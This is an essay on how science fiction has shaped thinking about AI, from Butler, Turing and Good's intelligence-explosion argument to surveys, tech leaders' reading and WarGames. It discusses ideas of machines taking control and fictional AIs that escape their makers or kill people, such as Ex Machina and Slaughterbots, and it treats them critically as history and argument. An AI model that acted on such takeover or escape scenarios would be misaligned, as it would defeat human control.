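# Science fiction and reasoning about machine intelligence: what stories contribute, where they mislead, and how they relate to formal argument

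## Stories, arguments and the early history of AI

People were reasoning about intelligent machines long before anyone could build one, and they did a good part of that reasoning in stories. Writers of plays, novels and magazine fiction worked out how a thinking machine might come about and what its makers would do next. Mathematicians and engineers read some of these stories, and when they began to write about machine intelligence themselves, around the middle of the twentieth century, several borrowed a scene or a title from fiction to make a point. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) still use novels and films, sometimes as illustration and sometimes as something closer to evidence, and they disagree about whether they should. More recently, the stories have also become training material for AI systems, which learn from huge collections of text that include a great deal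 of fiction about AI.

Science fiction is fiction set in a world that differs from ours by some imagined but supposedly possible change, often a technology. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), for example, the change is a race of machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm. The machines obey so thoroughly that they meddle in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), published on the web forum LessWrong, recounts the story in a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI.

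Narrative reasoning means working out what would happen by following particular characters and events in sequence. For example, someone might ask what a robot nurse would do if a patient refused a pill, then what the patient's daughter would do, and then what the hospital would do about the daughter.

A formal argument proceeds from stated premises by stated rules, so anyone can check each step. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good admired a computer program's proof that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. Readers can follow the proof without imagining any characters or events. It takes a triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, and compares it with itself read in reverse, as BOA. Side OA matches OB, side OB matches OA, and the angle between them is the same in both. The two triangles are therefore congruent,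 so the angle at A equals the angle at B.

An intuition is a judgement that seems right before any argument for it. Someone who hesitates to switch off a robot that begs for its life, without having a view on whether robots feel, is acting on an intuition. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. A chess program that wins by crashing its opponent's computer is badly aligned, because nobody wanted it to win that way. A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text and then gets further training to act as an assistant. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models.

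### Bruner's two modes of thought

The American psychologist Jerome Bruner gave a standard account of the contrast between story and argument in *Two Modes of Thought*, a chapter of his book *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds* (1986). He held that they are two distinct ways of ordering experience, which complement each other but cannot be reduced to one another, and that anyone who ignores either will miss much of how people think.

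Bruner called one of these modes "paradigmatic", or logico-scientific. Its goal is truth. According to an account of the chapter in Structure magazine, it uses hypotheses, tight analysis and verification to produce general, abstract results. The triangle proof is a pure example. The narrative mode deals with what people want and what becomes of their plans, which Bruner called the "vicissitudes of human intention" (quoted in a summary from Le Moyne College, 2023). It also lets the imagination explore possible worlds.

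People judge arguments and stories by different tests. In a passage reproduced by NASW (2016), an American association of science writers, Bruner wrote that arguments convince people of their truth and stories of their lifelikeness. An argument ultimately relies on procedures of formal or empirical proof, while a story establishes only that it seems true to life. So a critic attacks an argument by finding a false premise or an invalid step, and a story by saying that nobody would behave like that.

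Something can easily pass one test and fail the other. A well-told account of a murder that never took place is lifelike but false, and the triangle proof is not lifelike at all. People can confuse the two qualities because, as Bruner held, both stories and arguments are means of convincing. A reader may finish a novel believing that machines will one day revolt, only because the story was lifelike, and then hold that belief alongside others based on evidence without distinguishing between them.

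Bruner said he was putting his thesis "as baldly as possible", and actual texts fit it less neatly. Early writing about machine intelligence mixes the two modes freely, beginning with a letter to a New Zealand newspaper.

### Butler, Čapek and Turing

In the early 1860s Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he applied evolution to technology. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and Butler was not quite the first to make the connection. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea that machines might reproduce and evolve, traces the analogy to an 1860 passage by the American botanist Asa Gray and finds at least three authors who wrote about it at length over the next twenty years. Butler's version is the one that computer pioneers later read.

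Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch *Press* in June 1863, signed "Cellarius". Butler argued that machines, like animals, have a line of descent, which runs back to the lever, and that they change far faster than animals or plants. Human use does for machines what natural selection does for living things, and it can even make them smaller, as when the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century led to the watch. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would serve machines as intellect has served humanity. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what dogs and horses are to people, and thought they would probably be comfortable, since machines would need them to make repairs and build new machines.

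Butler's letter has no characters or plot. It is an argument by analogy, which a reader can check for weak points, and one is easy to find. If people choose which machines to keep, they will presumably keep the ones that serve them, so it is unclear why the process would ever produce masters. Butler answers that people come to depend on machines. Each year more people spend their lives tending them, and it gets harder to do without them. On this account, machines could become masters without wanting anything or even thinking.

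The ending is less respectable, because no answer could count against Butler's claim. He calls for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort, and says that if readers reply that this is impossible, their reply proves that the servitude has already begun.

Nine years later, Butler reworked the letter into part of a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872). Its narrator comes upon a country whose people once destroyed their advanced machinery, after a learned man's book persuaded them that the machines would supplant them. The destruction that the letter called for at its end has already happened in the novel. A reader of the letter has to judge whether its argument is sound, while a reader of the novel only has to believe that a people might be persuaded by it.

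Some readers took Butler's chapter on machines in *Erewhon* as a joke at Darwin's expense, and on 11 May 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin to deny it. He called the theory that machines would replace humanity "obviously absurd", and said he had included it to imply "see how easy it is to be plausible". He explained that defending an absurd proposition took only a little ingenuity, some distortion and a departure from strict scientific method. He had reason to play the idea down in a letter to Darwin, and in *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he described having seriously wondered whether living things were only very complicated mechanisms. Still, Butler himself warned that the best-known early account of machines taking over showed how easily an absurd idea can be made plausible.

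Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* was published in Prague in 1920 and first staged the following year. It introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers, which grow in power and intelligence and kill all but one human. Butler had imagined a drift that takes ages and that nobody, human or machine, decides on, whereas Čapek showed a quick revolt by workers with a grievance. Audiences in 1921, less than four years after the Russian revolution, could take the play to be about labour as easily as about machines.

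Alan Turing, the British mathematician whose work in the 1930s underlies the theory of computing, drew on Butler in a talk for the BBC discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He had been fond of *Erewhon* in his teens, and his mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. In the talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) asked listeners to assume for the sake of argument that such machines were possible and consider the consequences. He expected intellectuals to oppose the project for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably mistaken, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some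 stage, therefore, people should expect them to take control, in the way Butler mentions in *Erewhon*.

Turing gave reasons for thinking that machines would become cleverer than people, and concluded that they would therefore take control. He gave no reason for this second step, and cited Butler's novel instead. Butler did describe a mechanism, the slow growth of people's dependence on machines, but it differs from superior intellect, and Turing did not say how the two fit together. Historians also disagree about how far he was joking. In another BBC talk of the same year, he said that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium, which doesn't sound like an urgent warning.

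### Good's intelligence explosion

By then a related idea had appeared in mathematics, with no visible influence from fiction. In 1949 lectures quoted in lukeprog's timeline, John von Neumann argued that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build things more complex than themselves, in a process that can become "explosive".

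I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German ciphers during the war, applied the same word to intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the argument in a few sentences. With one missing step supplied, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
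2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, by large steps and quickly. (Good leaves this unsaid.)
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

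The argument holds through step 3. If people managed to design the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their work, which is the machine itself. Step 4 needs further assumptions. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, then every machine designs a better one, forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion needs gains that come fast and do not shrink in this way, and the definition guarantees neither.

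Good partly recognized the difficulty in the 1962 chapter, where he acknowledged that machine intelligence might have an upper limit but called it "odds on" that it did not. An editor of the volume added in a note that some scientific problems might take even a very good artificial intelligence a very long time to solve.

The argument is also conditional. It describes what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine, but gives no reason to think that anyone will. Good offered only opinions on that question, and labelled them as such. In 1962 he guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which counts against Good as a forecaster but does not affect the conditional argument. The argument and the forecast are harder to separate in a story, because a novelist who wants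 to show an intelligence explosion has to have somebody build the machine.

Directly after the proviso about control, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." "This point" could mean either the intelligence explosion or the need for control, but the passage that follows suggests he meant the explosion. It discusses B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money, and he took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the explosion.

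The paper gives no way to tell which science fiction Good had in mind. At the words "intelligence explosion" Good cites three works, all his own: a 1951 review of a book by D. R. Hartree, a 1959 research report for IBM, and the 1962 chapter. The reference list has more than a hundred items, none of them fiction. It includes a 1951 experiment by Jerome Bruner on the perception of colour but nothing by Turing. When the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), he replaced the remark about science fiction with an ellipsis.

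The text does mention one story, without title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it does not want to lose its job. Good treated this as an objection to step 3 and replied that the machine could improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment, until it was past recognition. The 1962 chapter contains the same objection and much the same answer without a story, supposing only that a machine might be selfish. The argument therefore did not need the story. Nor did it matter that the story was invented, because an objection of this kind only has to describe something that could happen.

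Estimating how likely something is takes more than that. Few people knew more than Good about estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred. In his 1965 paper, he called this one of the main difficulties in statistical information retrieval, the finding of stored items from clues, and he treated recall from memory as a special case of such retrieval. In 1953, building on an idea of Turing's, Good had published a way to estimate the chance that the next specimen in a collection will belong to a species not yet seen. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens. If a naturalist has netted 200 butterflies, and ten species are represented by a single butterfly each, the chance that the next one belongs to a new species is about ten in 200, or 5 per cent. But the method requires a sample of observations, and in 1965 there were no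 ultraintelligent machines to observe.

Bruner's test for stories, whether they are lifelike, is similarly hard to apply to machines more intelligent than humans. Readers can judge a jealous husband in a novel because they have known husbands. Butler's readers, Čapek's audience and Good himself had never met a machine cleverer than its makers. It is unclear what anyone can learn from a story about something nobody has observed.

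## How far fiction influences researchers, the public and officials

Stories can change what people think and do even if they are poor evidence about machines. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because nearly everyone has seen a film about a robot and few people can say what they would have thought without it. Interviews can show that a novel influenced someone, but not how many others it influenced. Experiments can measure an effect, but they usually test one short text on a few dozen or a few hundred readers, and the text is often about a subject other than AI.

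### Researchers

Sarah Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you...*, considers it very rare for science fiction to inspire an invention directly. People who want to prove its influence usually list inventions that appeared in a story before anyone built them, but she warns that these examples often turn out to be apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke gets credit for inventing the communications satellite in his fiction, but he proposed it in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*. A space elevator in Clarke's fiction did inspire the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who spent six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley that would haul things into space.

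Dillon, a professor of literature at Cambridge, looked for less spectacular kinds of influence. She and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. In *What AI researchers read*, they sorted the answers into six areas where literature plays a role: research focus, career choice, community formation, science communication, ethical thinking and the modelling of "sociotechnical futures", meaning the societies a new technology might bring about.

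Fiction's influence on research could be slight. One researcher in network technology recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) made his team think about a cooler interface when it came out, but gave them no research ideas. A researcher in affective computing, which deals with machines that recognise or respond to emotion, said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour. Another researcher cited Isaac Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine Susan Calvin is an expert on how robots think, as a key reason for wanting to work in cognitive robotics.

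Researchers also drew on books and films in conversations with each other and with outsiders. One major AI research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, and one interviewee took the names as a sign that she should read their books. Researchers mentioned films such as *The Terminator* when they explained their work to the public, sometimes only to say why it was nothing like the films. One researcher turned to Andrei Tarkovsky's films for ethical questions, and another to Flaubert's *Madame Bovary*. Science fiction dominated discussions of future societies, though the Bloomsbury group also came up as a model of life without jobs.

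Few of these examples involve someone getting a belief about intelligent machines from a story. Someone can go into robotics because of Asimov and later conclude that he was wrong about robots. The exception is the modelling of future societies, where researchers used novels to work out in detail what their research might lead to. If those novels share a bias, the researchers may well have picked it up.

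Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard called their work a pilot study, and twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is. If five of them had named the same novel as an influence, the true share among all AI researchers in the UK could be anywhere between about 9 and 49 per cent, even if the sample were random. Interviews are better for finding out which roles literature plays at all. If it plays a certain role for one researcher in ten, the chance that at least one of twenty will mention it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

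Self-reports would be a problem even with a bigger sample, because people remember the books they are proud of having read and like a good story about how their career began. A roboticist who credits Asimov might have become one anyway. Dillon also suggested that a shared canon may keep some people out of the field, since the interviews suggested that white Anglo-American men had written most of that canon. This is hard to study by interviewing only people who entered the field.

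Published papers provide evidence of fiction's influence on researchers that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, for the term "science fiction" and its variant spellings. It occurred in 83 papers, or 1.4 per cent. In 31 of these, the mention had no bearing on the research. In one, for example, a participant in a study of web searching mentioned looking for science fiction books. Of the remaining 52 papers, only ten were about robots or AI.

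Even the 52 papers relied on science fiction to very different degrees. One team took its idea for a new way of displaying distant parts of a large image from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which ships cross the galaxy by folding space, and might never have had the idea otherwise. Another used a line from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* as the title of a study of conflict between people and artificial agents. In several others, the only reference was a remark that the robots of science fiction were becoming real. These papers would have been much the same without the reference.

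The count probably misses a good deal. The search would not find a paper that mentions the Terminator but never uses the term "science fiction", and few engineers cite the novels they read as teenagers. Jordan and colleagues suspected that explicit mentions were only a fraction of the real inspiration. They also found that 37 of the 52 papers dated from 2010 or later, but they did not adjust for the number of papers published each year, so the increase may partly reflect a bigger conference.

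Avery Wiscomb's *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (2021) uses a third method, comparing about 37,000 of Herbert Simon's documents with some 450 books from his library. Simon was one of the founders of AI and helped write the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. He had read, loved and translated Greek and Roman tragedies, and Wiscomb interprets Simon's first book, *Administrative Behavior*, in light of them. In Wiscomb's account, the kind of individual described in that book then "transmigrated" into the Logic Theorist. Simon also sought out the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges to talk about free will.

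An archive can show what someone owned, annotated and wrote about at the time, which is better evidence than his recollections fifty years later. The link between tragedy and computer program still depends on Wiscomb's interpretation, and Simon was only one, unusually well-read person. But if Wiscomb is right, some of the literature that shaped early AI had no machines in it, and a search for "science fiction" would miss it.

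### Company leaders

The heads of technology companies are easier to study in one respect, because they often talk publicly about what they read. They mention Iain M. Banks most often. His Culture novels describe an abundant galactic society without money or compulsory work, where vastly superior machines called Minds run almost everything. Boucher and McAvan (2026) collected the endorsements in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*. Elon Musk has called himself a "utopian anarchist" of the kind Banks described, Jeff Bezos has called Banks a huge personal favourite, and Mark Zuckerberg chose the Culture novel *The Player of Games* for his book club. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, considers the series the best picture of a future after human-level AI. Boucher and McAvan also include Sam Altman of OpenAI, on the thinner evidence that commentators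 often associate his company with the Culture.

These are mostly remarks from interviews and social media, and they are weak evidence of how the books affected anyone's thinking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written two long essays in which readers can compare the novel with the argument.

The first, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, appeared in October 2024 and describes how AI might improve the world. Amodei complains about the "sci-fi" tone of much writing about AI. He thinks it makes people take the claims less seriously and carries unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable. He leaves science fiction out of his discussion of medicine, poverty and government, but turns to *The Player of Games* at the end. In the novel, a man from the Culture visits a brutal empire that chooses its leaders through an elaborate game. Players' strategies tend to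 reflect their political outlook, and the visitor beats the emperor. Amodei concludes that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy".

Banks decided who would win the game, so the victory is no evidence that such values win in reality. Amodei also gives a reason that doesn't depend on the novel, and that readers can dispute with examples from history. He argues that fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to oppose, and that small decisions based on them add up over time in a way that destructive impulses often don't. In a footnote, he admits to breaking his own rule about science fiction and defends the genre as "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future".

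Amodei's second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, came out on 26 January 2026 and deals with the dangers of AI. It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity before an alien civilisation says she would ask the aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. The essay takes its title from her question, and near the end Amodei imagines, as Sagan did, thousands of worlds going through the same trial. Yet he also criticises people who discussed AI risk in 2023 and 2024 in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

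Amodei bases the essay's list of dangers on a thought experiment that doesn't depend on Sagan's *Contact*. He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. The film may matter more for the essay's framing, which compares the arrival of powerful AI to adolescence. Adolescents cannot decide to remain children, so anyone who accepts the comparison has partly accepted that powerful AI is coming whatever people do. Amodei argues for that separately, on the grounds that the recipe is simple and that if one company or country stopped, others would carry on. Those are the claims to examine, since the astronomer's question in the film takes them for granted.

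Critics say that technology leaders treat science fiction novels as plans. The British science fiction writer Charles Stross argued this in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop...*, a 2023 opinion article for Scientific American. His examples included Musk's plan to colonise Mars, Bezos's preference for giant orbital habitats, and the $10 billion that Zuckerberg had spent on the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. He also quoted a well-known joke by the game designer Alex Blechman, in which an author invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale and a company proudly announces that it has built one. Stross pointed out that science fiction writers work to entertain and to earn a living, that "any foresight is strictly coincidental", and that they recycle earlier writers' work, including its politics.

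Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, reached a similar view after moving to Silicon Valley. *What Is Up With These Tech Billionaires?* (2025), a Rolling Stone interview with him, describes his surprise that a culture that called itself scientific and data-driven drew its ideas more from science fiction than from science. Becker's complaint differs from the joke about the Torment Nexus because a founder could understand a novel perfectly, share its author's hopes, and still be wrong about whether the technology in it is physically possible.

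Some of the critics' evidence is good. Zuckerberg took the name Meta from *Snow Crash*, as Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) recounts, a novel in which the virtual world is a consolation for people whose government has collapsed. In January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and Pentagon leaders that he wanted to "make Star Trek real", although *Star Trek* depicts a society that has given up money and nationalism. According to the essay, both men took the look of a story and left out its politics.

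But it is not always clear who is misreading. The same essay presents Asimov's *Foundation* novels, which Musk has cited as an influence, as a defence of checks and balances and democratic deliberation. Its main evidence is the Second Foundation, a network of scholars that works in secret for centuries. That secrecy fits poorly with a defence of democracy, and a founder who concluded from the novels that a few clever people should steer history would not have misread them badly.

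The economics writer Noah Smith replied to Stross in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that he could find hardly any Torment Nexuses on the list. Science fiction generally presents space settlements and longer lives favorably, and it depicts friendly AIs, such as R2-D2 and Data, as well as murderous ones. People who build AI say they want the friendly kind. Smith conceded that warnings sometimes backfire. After Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of 1980s bond traders, readers asked him how to become bond traders.

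Smith's other point, which is harder to answer, is that science fiction contains socialists, libertarians and everything in between, so a rich entrepreneur who learns from it that rich entrepreneurs are heroes probably already wanted to hear that. If so, his politics shaped his reading rather than the reverse. Smith could think of only one way to test whether literature changes a society's values, by comparing places before and after a censor banned certain books. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, since governments tend to impose censorship because values are already shifting.

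Boucher and McAvan are much more hostile to the industry than Smith, but they also don't claim that novels caused its plans. In their view, the Culture gives company leaders a ready-made way to justify what they are already doing. The novels make rule by superior machines look humane, and they contain an agency called Special Circumstances that does bad things for good ends. Their view seems the best reading of the evidence so far. Naming a company, or one of the barges where Musk lands his rockets, after something in a book shows only that someone liked the book. To show that the book changed a plan, a critic would need to find a decision that makes no commercial or technical sense without it. The Metaverse does not clearly meet that test, because a company that sells social networks had obvious reasons to want it.

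### The public

Most people who have opinions about AI have also seen films about it. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of a list of films that included *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey, 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, though the question combined very different sources. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites both figures in its background section and reports a separate survey, conducted in July 2019, of 10,005 people in eight countries.

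Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to describe their feelings about AI in their own words. The researchers sorted the answers under 92 labels, one of which was "AI takes over", and combined these into the four groups in their title. The mix of feelings varied by country. A survey of this kind doesn't show where the feelings came from. Someone may fear a takeover because of *The Terminator*, a newspaper article or their own reasoning.

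Films supply the vocabulary. Jordan and colleagues describe a 2017 study of 22 people who had attended a match between a human and a machine at the board game Go. When interviewers asked what the term AI brought to mind, most of the spectators talked about films, naming Skynet from *The Terminator*, HAL from *2001* and the machines from *The Matrix*. All three try to kill people, but it doesn't follow that the spectators expected the Go program to do so.

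Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76 per cent of Americans thought AI would have a positive effect on their lives, two years after the CBS poll found that most respondents had seen at least one of the films. This suggests that frightening films don't simply make people afraid of AI, although people might have been even more optimistic without films such as The Terminator. Testing this would require giving a story to one group of people, withholding it from another, and comparing the two groups.

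Psychologists have studied how stories influence people, mostly using stories about subjects other than machine intelligence. Much of this work uses the idea of transportation, or absorption in a story. Transported readers picture the events, feel for the characters and pay attention to little else. They may be less inclined to argue with what they read, and the events may feel a little like their own experience.

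In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock tested whether absorption in a story affects readers' beliefs. Their main story was about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. In the first experiment, 97 participants read a story, filled in a questionnaire about how absorbed they had been, and answered questions about the real world, such as how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Participants who were more absorbed held beliefs closer to those the story implied. In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 participants to mark any passage that rang false, and those who were more absorbed marked fewer.

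That alone would not show that absorption changes beliefs, because people who already feared psychiatric patients might have found the story more gripping. The third experiment, with 274 participants, repeated the first result and had the same weakness. In the fourth, with 258, Green and Brock told some participants to read in a way meant to keep them from becoming absorbed in the story. These participants were less absorbed, and they also agreed less with what the story implied. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference, so readers evidently did not discount it for being invented.

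In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had 81 participants read either a story in which characters made true and false statements about the real world, or a control story without them. Some participants answered questions about the topics of those statements straight away, and others two weeks later. The false statements had a large effect on readers' beliefs at once, and a larger one after two weeks. Readers were also less certain of their beliefs just after reading, but their certainty was back to normal two weeks later.

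Psychologists call this growth over time a sleeper effect. One explanation is that people forget where they heard something sooner than they forget the thing itself. Just after reading a story, they can discount a claim because they remember it came from fiction, but two weeks later they may remember only the claim. This would be a problem for beliefs about AI, since most people saw films like *The Terminator* long ago. But the experiment divided only 81 people among several conditions, and a single experiment with such small groups can easily exaggerate an effect.

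Across many experiments, stories have a small but real average effect on people's beliefs and attitudes. In *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives* (2016), Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled 37 results on beliefs, from 7,376 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and agreeing with it. For attitudes it was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 means roughly that a randomly chosen person who got the story will lean further towards its message than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect.

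It is plausible that fiction persuades readers most when its subject is unfamiliar, as superintelligent computers are, but the evidence is weak. In earlier experiments, Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis (1997) gave students at Princeton and Yale a story set at one of the two universities, in which characters made weak and unsupported claims. Students accepted the claims more readily when the story was set at the other university, apparently because they knew enough about their own campus to be sceptical. When Christian Wheeler, Green and Brock repeated the experiments in 1999, stories again changed beliefs, but the difference between familiar and unfamiliar settings did not reliably appear.

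None of these stories was about AI, and reading a few pages once is a poor model of watching forty years of films. A lifetime of exposure might have more effect than one story, or it might have less, since viewers get used to killer robots and learn to laugh at them. An experiment with a single story cannot show which is true, because its control group has already seen the films.

### Officials

Fiction can affect policy through public opinion, because voters influence governments. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter examined this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on "killer robots", weapons that would choose and attack targets without a human decision. They asked respondents which films they had seen, and reminded some of them of science fiction before asking what they thought of such weapons. Respondents who had watched more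 films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder had little effect by itself, but it seemed to strengthen the opposition of people who had seen a lot of these films.

Young and Carpenter controlled who got the reminder, but not who had grown up watching *The Terminator*. Their experiment therefore supports a claim about reminders, while temperament or politics might explain the correlation between viewing and opinion. The result is still useful to campaigners, because a comparison with the Terminator will probably have the most effect on people who already know the films, and little effect on anyone else.

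Some campaigners have made their own fiction. In November 2017 Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. In it, palm-sized drones with face recognition and explosive charges escape their makers' control and kill politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the component technologies already exist. The campaigners showed the film in Geneva, where diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and it drew millions of views online.

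The film at least got experts to argue about specifics. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, attacked it in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. He accepted that someone could build a small lethal drone, but objected to the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce them, terrorists would get them in bulk, and nobody would develop a defence. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine. Eight years later, diplomats had still not agreed on a ban. That doesn't prove the film failed, because the states with the most advanced weapons had strong reasons to resist a ban regardless of the film.

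It is also hard to tell how a story affects an official who reads it alone. US Vice-President J. D. Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future, but an official can read something without acting on it.

The best-documented case involves a much older film, *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer from home and nearly sets off a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), a few days later Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after the meeting, Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145,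 that set the first broad national policy on government computer security.

Unlike the stories about company founders, Kaplan's account includes a date, a question, an answer from somebody who had checked, and a signed document. Congressional records also mention the film. A House subcommittee showed a clip from it at a hearing on computer security in September 1983, and the committee report on a computer crime bill the following year called the film's depiction of automatic dialling realistic.

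Experts already knew about the problem that *WarGames* dramatized. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in 1967, sixteen years before the film, that computers many people could reach from a distance would be insecure, and the screenwriters had consulted him. The film brought the problem to the attention of a president who could order an inquiry. The inquiry then established whether the Pentagon's computers were vulnerable, which a film cannot do. Had Vessey reported that they were safe, the film would presumably not have affected policy.

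Officials took up only one of the film's two frightening ideas. The first is that a boy can break into a military computer, and the second is that the computer in charge of the missiles cannot tell a game from a war. The directive and the bill dealt with break-ins but not with the risk of putting such a computer in charge of missiles.

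## What a plot requires, and how it biases the picture of machines

At the end of *WarGames*, the military computer plays noughts and crosses against itself, runs through every nuclear war it can simulate, finds that nobody can win, and calls off its attack with seconds to spare. The screenwriters needed this late reversal because an audience that has spent two hours dreading a war wants to see it prevented, but nothing about computers makes such a reversal likely.

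Most storytellers need a conflict, characters a reader can follow, a contest that people might win, and an ending. These needs have little to do with how machines work, and writers adjust the machine to fit the story. If most of them adjust it in the same direction, the public gets a biased picture of machines even when each writer is careful and well informed.

### How a plot changes a machine

A conflict usually requires two parties that want incompatible things. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which sums up four workshops with more than 150 experts, notes that a perfect world makes a dull story because nothing goes wrong in it. Writers therefore tend to give the machine a purpose that clashes with somebody else's. But a machine can do harm without any such purpose. For example, a program can wrongly turn down loan applications from one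 part of town, and the applicants may never find out. A novelist could write a good book about one of those applicants, but the program would hardly appear in it. The Royal Society lists biased automated decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure among the existing problems that are hard to turn into gripping stories.

Readers follow a character by working out what it wants and what it will do next, so writers usually give a machine character desires and fears much like the reader's. In *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, Isabella Hermann (2021) argues that writers choose certain kinds of AI, such as humanoid robots and all-powerful systems, mainly because they want to tell dramatic stories. She thinks people tend to assume the reverse, that AI inspires the drama.

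On screen, a character also needs a face or at least a voice, and film-makers get both from actors. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the robot Ava makes a young programmer fall in love with her and then escapes. For the film to work, the audience has to understand that she is a robot and then, like him, stop thinking about it. Novelists have more freedom. The Royal Society mentions Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, whose AI runs on a mainframe computer, and Banks's Culture novels with their Minds. Fictional machines may therefore look human more because of the needs of film than because of the needs of storytelling in general.

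The need for characters also affects how stories portray the makers of AI. In *Ex Machina* a single genius builds Ava in secret at his house in the wilderness, which Hermann finds unbelievable. Large organisations build advanced AI, but a film cannot introduce a thousand engineers and their managers.

If a story is about a contest that people might win, the machine has to be strong enough to frighten them but weak enough to lose. In a 2002 passage quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes beating off an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch". In the film *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer VIKI controls the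 new household robots, but it has one core that the heroes can reach and destroy. Authors also have trouble writing any mind greater than their own, which tends to keep fictional machines beatable.

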